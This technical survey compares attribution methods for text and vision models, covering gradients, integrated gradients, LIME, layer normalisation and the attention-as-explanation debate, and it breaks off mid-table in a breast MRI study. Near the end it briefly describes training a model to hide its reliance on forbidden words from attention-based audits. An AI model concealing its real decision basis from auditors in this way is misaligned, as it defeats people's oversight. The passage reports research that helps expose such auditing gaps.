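The results for integrated gradients also depended on whether the gradients came from the logit or the probability. For a single gradient, this choice cannot change the ranking, because it multiplies every score in the text by the same positive number. Integrated gradients average over many points, and that number differs from point to point, so the choice changes how much each part of the path counts. In the Wikipedia comments, using probabilities lowered the method's precision for single words on BERT from 0.69 to 0.27 with the mask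 token.

Oddly, integrated gradients with a zero reference had the same precision on BERT as gradient times input, to two decimals, in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. Bastings and colleagues conclude that one integration step from zero works as well as a thousand. But a transformer's gradient normally changes between the zero reference and the input, so a flaw in the implementation could also explain the match. The results with the mask token as the reference are a safer guide to what integrated gradients can do.

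Even these results were worse than those of LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for randomly masked copies of the text. With 3,000 copies, its average precision on BERT was 0.99 for single words and 0.75 for each of the other rules.

### Masking words in ordinary text

Planted words are unusually strong evidence, so the ranking might differ for ordinary words. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, ran a deletion test on unaltered data. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), judging the sentiment of film reviews, and judging the sentiment of tweets. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, and the texts in the other two datasets averaged fewer than 30. For each task, they trained five copies of BERT, five of an LSTM and five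 of a small convolutional network (CNN).

They replaced the highest-scored 10% of tokens with a mask token, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured the network's F1 score at each stage. They scored each method by the area under the curve of F1 against the percentage of tokens masked, where lower is better. They tested vanilla gradients and gradient times input, but not integrated gradients.

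| Network and task | Vanilla gradients, length | Gradient times input, signed mean | Gradient times input, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 38.0 | 57.0 | 37.1 |
| BERT, reviews | 49.1 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| BERT, tweets | 39.3 | 55.5 | 37.0 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 34.2 | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| CNN, reviews | 49.0 | 62.1 | 49.2 |
| CNN, tweets | 35.7 | 64.5 | 35.9 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 38.3 | 49.5 | 38.0 |
| LSTM, reviews | 36.2 | 43.6 | 36.0 |
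| LSTM, tweets | 37.2 | 48.7 | 36.8 |

The signed mean in the middle column is the dot product divided by the number of values in the vector, so it ranks words the same way as ordinary gradient times input. The last column instead uses the length of the vector of products, which discards the signs. This version had the best score of all the methods in the study in five of the nine cases. But it never beat the length of the plain gradient by more than 2.6 points, and the standard deviations across the five copies were about 2 to 3 points in those cases. Multiplying by the input made little difference here, whereas keeping the signs lowered the score by 7 to 29 points.

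Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging over so many values smooths out the differences between words. That cannot be the whole explanation, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. A more likely cause is that positive and negative products cancel out. In Atanasova and colleagues' tests, plain gradients did equally well with the mean and the length (37.98 and 38.01 for BERT on e-SNLI), probably because the software took absolute values before averaging. Bastings and colleagues kept the signs, which would explain why the mean did so badly in their tests.

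A random ranking scored 56.1 on e-SNLI, 49.3 on the reviews and 56.5 on the tweets. Gradient length was therefore no better than chance on the reviews with BERT or the CNN. The LSTM's lower score there may just reflect its poor predictions, which had an F1 of 0.57 before masking. Signed gradient times input scored near chance with BERT on the two short-text tasks and well below chance on the reviews.

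The two studies agree on BERT but not on the LSTM. On the LSTM, gradient times input beat the length of the gradient in the planted-word test but lost to it on all three tasks in the masking test. The replacement value may partly explain the difference, because gradient times input is suited to replacement with zeros, and Atanasova and colleagues inserted a mask token, which has its own vector.

### Why layer normalisation cancels the dot product

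Layer normalisation, a step in transformers, can make gradient times input fail outright. It takes a token's vector, subtracts the mean of its values and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Doubling all the values doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result stays the same.

Suppose the output depends on a vector x only through its normalised version. Then for every positive number c

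f(cx) = f(x)

Differentiate both sides with respect to c. The right side does not contain c, so its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, the left side gives

Σⱼ xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ = 0, with the derivatives taken at cx.

Setting c = 1 shows that the dot product of the vector and its gradient is zero, however important the word is. The length of the gradient can be nonzero. For example, f = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) ignores the scale of its input. At (3, 4) the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The dot product is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, but the length of the gradient is 0.16.

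The signed mean fails for a similar reason. Because layer normalisation subtracts the mean, adding the same number to every value doesn't change the output. Differentiating f(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) with respect to c shows that the derivatives add up to zero, so their mean is zero.

This explains a strange pattern in the BERT results of Bastings and colleagues. BERT adds position and segment vectors to each word's vector, then normalises the sum before the first layer, so the signed mean of a word's gradient should contain only rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the derivatives are larger, but their sign is arbitrary, so a planted word should rank near the top in some texts and near the bottom in about as many others. On SST-2, precision for single words was 0.41, far above chance, but the mean rank was 12, about what a random ranking would give. The precision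 also changed slightly when they switched from logits to probabilities. That switch cannot alter the true ranking of a single gradient, so only rounding could have caused the change.

For gradient times input, the zero applies to the sum of the vectors and not to the word's own part. If the word's vector is w, the other two vectors add up to p, and the gradient is g, then (w + p) · g = 0, so

w · g = −p · g

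The word's score is thus the score of its position and segment with the sign reversed, which users are unlikely to expect. On SST-2, gradient times input ranked the single planted word first in 29% of texts, and the word's mean rank was 17. In the other 71%, its mean rank was therefore about (17 − 0.29) / 0.71 = 23.5, near the bottom of the ranking for such short sentences. The word's score was evidently large in magnitude but often had the wrong sign.

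Signed gradient times input also did badly on the CNN and the LSTM of Atanasova and colleagues, whose descriptions of these networks don't mention layer normalisation, so layer normalisation is not the only problem. The exact result also doesn't hold for every transformer. Many later ones normalise a copy of the vector inside each layer and also pass on the original, so the output can still depend on the original's scale.

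### A remedy for transformers

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed how gradient times input scores pass backwards through each part of a transformer. For layer normalisation, they derived the relation

total score before the step = ε / (ε + variance) × total score after the step

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total gets through. Without ε, it would be zero, as in the derivation.

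They found a second problem in attention, which multiplies token vectors by weights that depend on those same vectors. The derivative counts both influences, just as gradient times input for y = x × x gives x × 2x = 2x², twice the actual output. The scores of some attention heads can therefore be too large and those of others too small.

To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient times input as usual. In the example at (3, 4), holding the divisor constant at 5 gives a gradient of (0.2, 0) and scores of (0.6, 0), which add up to the output of 0.6. The change takes a few lines of code and no extra computing time.

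Ali and colleagues tested this on seven text datasets, including SST-2, IMDB and several sets of tweets. In one test, they started from a text of unknown-word tokens and restored the highest-scored words first, as in the insertion test. In the other, they removed the words with the smallest absolute scores first and measured the squared change in the logits. These are averages over the seven datasets:

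| | Restoring top words (higher is better) | Removing bottom words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.553 | 3.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.709 | 2.31 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.721 | 2.22 |
| Constant divisor in layer normalisation | 0.763 | 1.85 |
| Both constant | 0.770 | 1.76 |

Most of the improvement came from layer normalisation, as the analysis predicts. Ordinary gradient times input still did much better than random, so the lost total does not always ruin the ranking. The amount of damage may depend on the architecture and on whether one computes the scores before or after the first normalisation. Ali and colleagues did not test the length of the gradient or integrated gradients here, so it is unknown whether the corrected method would beat the best method for BERT in the planted-word test.

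### Text mosaics and newer shortcut studies

Integrated gradients did best overall in a later comparison by Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (*TextFocus*, 2024), which used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They joined sentences from different classes into one text, much as Rao and colleagues put photographs into a grid. A method does better on this test when it gives positive scores to sentences from the class it is explaining and negative scores to the others.

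This conflicts less with the planted-word results than it seems to. Mariotti and colleagues reduced plain gradients to scores by taking the signed mean, the version that had failed on BERT, because their measure needs negative scores. The length of the gradient is never negative, so it could not have done well. They also computed integrated gradients more carefully, adding steps until the scores summed to within 1% of the correct total. However, their test assumes that the evidence for a class lies only in sentences with that label, which is less certain than when the evidence is a planted word.

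*DBR* (2025), a method for training language models to rely less on shortcuts, combines the two approaches. It searches for shortcut words using the length of the integrated gradients vector instead of its sum. The resulting scores no longer satisfy completeness, which applies to the signed sum. Bastings and colleagues did not test this combination, and *DBR* also starts from probabilities, which lowered precision for ordinary integrated gradients on BERT.

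*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still recommends the planted-word protocol because, unlike human annotations, it gives controlled evidence of what a model relies on. However, the published figures come from a single training run of each network, and both the LSTM and BERT are much smaller than current language models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) introduces a method for detecting shortcuts that finds the attention heads that respond to a shortcut and splits their output into per-token scores. It compares this method with integrated gradients and LIME, but not with the length of the gradient, which had found the planted words in BERT more reliably than either.

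## Attention weights against gradients in text classifiers

Many text classifiers contain an attention layer, whose weights give every word a score without a backward pass. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether these scores explain predictions as faithfully as gradient-based ones. A short calculation explains much of what they found in their experiments.

### What attention weights leave out

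Take a classifier with a single attention layer. It computes a vector vᵢ for each token i, known as the value vector, and adds these vectors up using the attention weights αᵢ. A linear layer with weights u then turns the sum into the logit of a class. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

f = u · (α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ) = α₁e₁ + … + αₙeₙ, where eᵢ = u · vᵢ

The number eᵢ is the logit that token i would produce if it received all the attention. The token's actual contribution is αᵢeᵢ, but an attention map shows only αᵢ. Suppose a review consists of the words "dull" and "gorgeous", and the class is "positive":

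| | Attention weight | Effect on the logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| gorgeous | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |

"Dull" gets the most attention but counts against the "positive" class, so someone who read the attention map as a list of reasons for that class would pick the wrong word.

The gradient supplies the missing factor. If we treat the attention weights as separate inputs, the derivative of f with respect to αᵢ is eᵢ, so

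αᵢ × ∂f/∂αᵢ = αᵢeᵢ

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient therefore gives −0.7 and 0.6, the same contributions as in the table. This is gradient times input with the attention weights as the input, and it is exact because the logit is linear in those weights. It is also class-specific, since each class has its own u. Researchers have tested this property on images too.

Even in this simple case, the contributions depend partly on how the network stores its constants. Adding 1 to both effects and subtracting 1 from the constant in the logit leaves the output the same for every text, because the attention weights add up to one. But the contributions become 0 and 0.9, so "dull" now looks neutral. Attention times gradient can therefore give different scores to two networks with identical outputs, which violates one of the axioms for integrated gradients.

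The effect eᵢ depends on both the length and the direction of the value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, after applying the linear step that follows the weighted sum. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, got large attention weights but had short vectors, so it added little. Its attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) also includes direction, so its scores can be negative. In its removal tests on language models, raw attention weights did worst of four measures. Both papers measure what a token adds to the layer's output, not to the logit of a particular class.

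### Mixing, skip connections and several layers

In a classifier with more than one layer, an attention map can be badly misleading because each layer blends tokens. Suppose the text is "not good". In the first layer, the position of "good" takes 90% of its new vector from "not" and 10% from "good", while the position of "not" keeps only its own word. The second layer then takes 80% from the position of "good" and 20% from the position of "not". Its attention map gives "good" a score of 0.8, but tracing the weights back to the words gives "good" 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and "not" 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92.

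Skip connections change these shares again, because they add each position's old vector to the new mix. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all layers, usually gives the old vector and the mix equal weight. If the first layer has a skip connection, the position of "good" then holds 55% "good" and 45% "not", and the final shares are 0.44 and 0.56. The true balance depends on the sizes and directions of the vectors, which are not part of the rollout calculation. Like raw attention, rollout has no negative scores and gives the same map for every class.

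Backpropagation to the words covers all of these paths and one that neither attention map includes. Changing a word also changes how much attention it receives. A softmax turns the raw attention scores into weights, and the derivative of the logit with respect to token i's raw score is αᵢ(eᵢ − f). In the example with "dull" and "gorgeous", f is −0.1, so the derivatives are 0.7 × (−0.9) = −0.63 and 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.63. A little more attention to "dull" lowers the logit because it takes attention away from "gorgeous". Researchers can include this path or hold the attention weights fixed, as Ali and colleagues did in their correction for transformers.

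Attention times gradient at a single layer is less complete than a gradient with respect to the input words. It scores positions that may already combine information from several words, and it misses any information the skip connection carries past that layer.

### Do attention weights agree with gradients?

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both claims on seven two-class datasets of reviews, news, tweets and medical records, and on question answering and SNLI sentence pairs.

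The main model was a bidirectional LSTM followed by a single attention layer. The comparison model, called "averaging", processes each word separately, so information from different words does not mix before the attention layer.

They compared the attention weights with two other scores. The first is the absolute derivative of the output with respect to the word's entry in the vocabulary, with the attention weights held fixed. By the chain rule, this is the absolute value of the dot product of the word's vector and its gradient, so what they call the gradient is the absolute value of gradient times input. The second, leave-one-out, is the change in the output when the word is removed.

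They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%, if there are no ties. Ranges in this selection cover the different predicted classes:

| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradient | Averaging: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out |
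|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
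| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

As the calculation predicts, agreement is much higher in the averaging model. Without mixing, a word's gradient times input contains its own attention weight as a factor. In the LSTM, a word can affect the output through every position, so its own attention weight matters less.

Low values of τ could also come from the many irrelevant words in a text, whose ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and that attention and gradients might still agree on the few most important words. But noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and those two agreed considerably better than either did with attention, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the correct answer, so the correlations show disagreement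 but don't prove which measure is wrong.

#### Other weights, same prediction

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained LSTM's internal vectors and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had received a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as any weights could be. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01.

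The main exception was the diabetes dataset. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights usually changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words there are strong evidence for the diagnosis, so the model depends on attending to them.

An LSTM can spread the same evidence over many positions, which would explain why the attention weights often made so little difference. If three positions have effects of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the logit stays between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are. Measuring changes in probability also hides some changes in the logit, since a rise from 5 to 7 raises the probability by only 0.006.

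### How many tokens must go before the decision changes?

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the attention layer more directly. They set a token's attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They deliberately chose this easier test, which removes a position's vector from the attention layer but leaves the original word in the text. Even a good result would therefore not show that attention identifies the right words.

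The 24 models classified Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon or Yelp reviews, which had five or ten possible values. Half of the models had one attention layer over all the words. The other half applied attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these models the test removed sentences. The layer before attention was a recurrent encoder that read the whole sequence, a convolutional encoder that combined each token with its two neighbours on either side, or absent.

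Removing the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but often neither removal changed the model's decision. In the two-level recurrent models, this was the case for 84% to 90% of documents, although most documents had only a few sentences.

They then removed tokens in order until the decision changed. They ranked the tokens in four ways: randomly, by attention weight, by the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of the weight and that derivative. A better ranking should change the decision with fewer removals.

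Attention often did better than random, but in the 16 models with an encoder it was clearly worse than the derivative. In all 16, the derivative needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more, and in ten of them it needed fewer for more than half of the documents. The product of attention and the derivative often needed slightly fewer removals than the derivative alone.

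The simple model explains why. If f is the logit before removal, removing token i and rescaling the other weights lowers the logit by

αᵢ(eᵢ − f) / (1 − αᵢ)

A token matters here if it has a large weight and its effect differs from the weighted average, f. Removing "dull" raises the logit from −0.1 to 2, so ranking tokens by attention can put first those whose removal strengthens the decision. Ranking by the derivative avoids this but doesn't account for the token's weight. This may be why removing the token ranked first by the derivative changed the decision less often than removing the one ranked first by attention in 14 of the 24 models. It may also be why removing the token ranked first by the product of weight and derivative changed the decision more often than attention's first-ranked token in all 24.

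The type of encoder mattered as much as the ranking. In models with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer, the decision often didn't change until most of the weights had been removed. It changed earlier with convolutional encoders and much earlier without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, though their product was often better than either. This supports the idea that recurrent encoders spread evidence over many positions, and it means the case against attention applies only to models that mix information across tokens before the attention layer.

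Serrano and Smith point out that a change of decision is a strict criterion, because attention might correctly mark tokens that matter for other classes. They also take derivatives with respect to attention weights rather than words. The experiment therefore does not test vanilla gradients or the other three methods in their usual form, though it does show that attention leaves out useful information.

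### How often is the sign wrong?

The most attended word in the example counts against the class. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens. The test removes the token with the largest absolute score and checks how the model's confidence in the predicted class changes. Confidence should fall if the score was positive and rise if it was negative. The violation rate is the share of inputs for which confidence moves in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing tokens: cutting them out, setting their attention to zero, and replacing them with a mask token or a vector of zeros.

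They used nine datasets, seven of them text tasks such as sentiment, news topics and SNLI. The text models were LSTMs and small convolutional networks with one of two types of attention. The other two datasets contained questions about images. On these, they tested two simpler attention models and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT. The table averages over the datasets and gives comprehensiveness as well, where higher is better:

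| Method | Simpler models: violations | Simpler models: comprehensiveness | Transformers: violations | Transformers: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 42.5% | 0.060 | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 0.248 | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention times vector length | 24.4% | 0.257 | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 0.310 | 50.1% | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 0.370 | 41.9% | 0.120 |
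| Attention times gradient | 6.9% | 0.359 | 28.7% | 0.127 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | not applicable | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | not applicable | not applicable | 21.2% | 0.318 |

On the simpler models, the three gradient-based methods beat raw attention on both measures. Attention times gradient had the fewest violations, and integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness.

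On the transformers, gradient times input had the wrong sign about half the time, no better than the random ranking. Layer normalisation may be partly responsible, since it can cancel the dot product of a token's vector and its gradient. Raw attention beat both gradient times input and integrated gradients on comprehensiveness. Attention times gradient from the last layer had fewer violations than raw attention but slightly lower comprehensiveness. Combining the products from all layers did best on both measures, possibly because much of the evidence moves between tokens before the last layer. These transformers answered questions about images, so the results may not apply to transformers that classify text.

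Attention has no negative values, so it fails the test whenever the most attended token counts against the prediction. Liu and colleagues checked whether this was the whole problem by adding parts of the gradient to the attention weights:

| Violation rate | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention times the gradient's sign | 16% | 18% | 27% |
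| Attention times the gradient's size | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention times the full gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The gradient's sign corrects the direction of a token's score without changing which token ranks first. The gradient's size changes which token ranks first but leaves every score positive. The full gradient corrects the direction and also changes the ranking. Size alone still reduced violations at least as much as sign alone, probably because tokens with large effects tend to support the predicted class, so ranking them first avoids many errors.

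The test is harsh on methods whose scores express only importance. A reader who takes an attention weight to mean only that a word mattered is not misled when the word counts against the class. Absolute values of vanilla gradients also have no signs, but Liu and colleagues did not include them. The test also covers only one token per input and counts a tiny change in confidence the same as a large one. When Liu and colleagues added layers to the text models on Yelp and SST, violations rose for almost every method, including the gradient-based ones.

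### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing. They object to the experiments with alternative attention weights because a trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights by hand breaks that connection. Searching for alternative weights separately for each text also leaves a lot of freedom, since an average IMDB review has 179 weights and the output is a single number.

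For example, suppose three tokens have effects of 2, 1 and 0. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a logit of 1, though they weight different tokens. If the model used the second set, its output came entirely from the second token, and the existence of the first set does not change that. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides an explanation, not necessarily the only one.

They also tested whether the models needed attention, using an LSTM like Jain and Wallace's. With equal attention weights for all tokens, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, so they excluded both datasets as poor test cases. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations for the two-class tasks came from 20 Newsgroups, which means some of their most striking results concern a task that hardly requires attention. Attention maps are still a poor way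 to explain predictions on these datasets, because a heatmap of attention weights reveals little about a prediction if the weights barely affect the model's output.

In another experiment, they trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and combined the results using fixed weights. If the LSTM's attention weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores:

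| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

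The LSTM's weights worked better than equal weights or the weights the simple network learned itself, so they were not arbitrary. This shows that they mark words that are informative about the label, but not that the LSTM relied on those words as the weights suggest. ROAR has the same limitation. The LSTM also read the whole text before choosing its weights, so the pattern of weights could itself reveal part of the answer.

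#### Training a model with different attention

The last row of the table comes from a second LSTM, the adversary, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the first LSTM's outputs with attention weights as different as possible from the first's. Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each text, whereas the adversary uses one set of parameters to produce the weights for all texts.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two sets of attention weights, from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different tokens. The weights of an LSTM trained only to imitate the original model's outputs diverged from the original's by 0.04 to 0.10. Adversaries reached 0.41 to 0.51 with no real loss of accuracy, and their outputs differed from the original's by 0.014 to 0.036 on average. On IMDB, one adversary reached 0.69 with an F1 score of 0.888, compared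 with 0.902 for the original.

The defence therefore confirms part of the criticism, since models with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that such models are harder to find than the search on individual texts suggests. They also trained LSTMs from different random starting points and found that attention for the negative diabetes cases varied widely from this alone, which makes a large divergence on those cases less meaningful.

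The simple network usually performed poorly when given the adversary's weights. On IMDB, it scored 0.700 with them, although the adversary itself scored 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful that the adversary's lacks. But the same result shows that an LSTM can classify reviews accurately while attending to uninformative words, presumably because its encoder has already moved the evidence to other positions.

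Neither kind of alternative settles whether the original model's attention is faithful. The adversary is a different model, so its attention may differ from the original's even if both are faithful. Removal tests on the original model, such as Serrano and Smith's, address the question more directly.

Later work found limits to adversarial attention and a more worrying use for it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the trained adversary to work for question answering or for judging sentence pairs. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), adversarial weights were harder to find when training tied the encoder's vectors more closely to the original words, which again points to mixing as the cause. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that developers can train a model to put little attention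 on forbidden words while still relying on them. An auditor who checked only the attention map could then approve a model that based its decisions on gender words, for example.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue more broadly that the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. If a plausible explanation is enough, it doesn't matter that others exist, and people should judge it. For those who want a faithful one, Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their own adversaries are a reason for caution.

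### Choosing a method for the purpose

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that most papers in this dispute share an unstated goal of showing a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. They see no reason to use attention for this, because attribution methods exist for that purpose. They find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradient-based scores when they could use those scores instead.

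One technical argument for using attribution methods instead of attention weights is that they usually cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe only one step. Attention weights are also not much more convenient, since computing a gradient takes about one line of code. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyzes an attention-based model mathematically and also finds that gradient-based methods and LIME give more insight than attention weights alone.

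This argument is about which methods address the right question, but such a method can still give poor answers. Gradient times input also covers the whole computation, but it did worse than raw attention on Liu and colleagues' transformers. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular attribution method and warn that a single score per word cannot fully explain a deep network's prediction, whichever method produces the score.

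The evidence also comes mostly from classifiers that read one text, where attention may matter least. Bastings and Filippova cite earlier work in which random attention weights hardly affected text classification, while equal weights substantially harmed translation. Even in translation, a gradient-based method matched words with their translations better than attention weights did. Kobayashi and colleagues got more accurate matches from attention by multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, so part of the problem there was again that the weights alone leave out this length.

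Attention remains useful for other purposes. Bastings and Filippova mention studies of what individual attention heads do in a transformer, and an experiment in which people finished a task faster with the help of attention trained on human labels.

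## Attention and gradient maps in a vision transformer for breast MRI

Gradient-based scores may beat attention weights in deletion and insertion tests only because they are class-specific, since those tests measure the model's confidence in one class. Poolpol and colleagues tested this explanation on a breast MRI classifier by averaging the gradient-based maps over all classes and checking whether they still beat attention. Their comparison included two older methods, attention rollout and its gradient-weighted version.

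### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout because late layers attend to positions that already mix many tokens. Write W for a layer's attention weights, averaged over its attention heads, with one row per receiving token. Write I for the identity matrix, in which each token keeps only its own vector. Then

A = 0.5 × I + 0.5 × W

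rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁ for a transformer with L layers

The matrix I represents the skip connection, and halving both matrices keeps the sum of each row at one. In a classifier, the row for the class token gives the attribution map.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, and measured how much its confidence changed when they blanked out each word. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. They still advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions about how information moves through the network.

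### Weighting attention by its gradient

Rollout cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed this by bringing in the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight. A few months later, they published a simpler version in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). For each layer, it computes

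G = average over heads of max(0, W × ∂f/∂W), multiplied entry by entry

and then multiplies the matrices I + G through the layers, as in rollout. The product of weight and gradient is the same one that gives a token's exact contribution in a text classifier with a single attention layer. The 2020 version uses scores from layer-wise relevance propagation in place of W.

Chefer and colleagues tested the methods on ViT-Base with the ImageNet validation set. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent:

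| Method | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Gradient times relevance (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Gradient times attention (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

When Chefer and colleagues explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, the 2020 method's first score improved from 17.03 to 16.04. They expected such a gain from a class-specific method. But the two classes differ only for images that the model gets wrong, so the gain doesn't show how much class information helps for images it gets right.

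Another of their experiments suggests that the 2020 method's advantage did not come only from class information. Replacing the gradient with the attention weight raised the score only to 18.23, still better than rollout's 20.05. This variant kept the method's relevance scores, and Chefer and colleagues observed that maps from ordinary relevance propagation hardly change with the class.

Grad-CAM did far worse than rollout here but far better on the breast scans. The two studies used the name for different calculations. Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention weights in the last layer as feature maps, one per head, while Poolpol and colleagues describe Grad-CAM for transformers as using the patches' vectors. Suppose a head gives two patches attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, with gradients of −1 and 2. Chefer and colleagues' version multiplies both weights by the average gradient,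 0.5, and returns 0.35 and 0.15, so it ranks the patches by attention alone. Gradient times attention, with negative values set to zero, returns 0 and 0.6.

In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted the method.

### The breast MRI experiment

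Poolpol and colleagues used 1,022 scans from a public challenge, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained on 792 scans, validated on 114 and tested on 116, with no patient in more than one group. A vision transformer called DINOv3 turns each slice of a scan into a vector, and a second transformer combines these vectors into a prediction.

The classifier's accuracy was only 0.57, and it found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an attribution method should describe a weak model as faithfully as a strong one. That is reasonable, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger model.

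The study compared last-layer attention and rollout with five gradient-based maps: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, gradient-weighted rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR. Grad-SAM sums gradient-weighted attention across layers instead of multiplying it through them. GMAR weights whole attention heads by the size of their gradients. The study did not include vanilla gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

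The main tests used attention masking to remove patches. Masking a patch stops other tokens from attending to it. If a token divides its attention 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three patches, masking the first changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The model then receives no information from the masked patch, and no black or grey square replaces it.

| Method | Deletion: one class | Deletion: averaged over classes | Insertion: one class | Insertion: averaged over classes |
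|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
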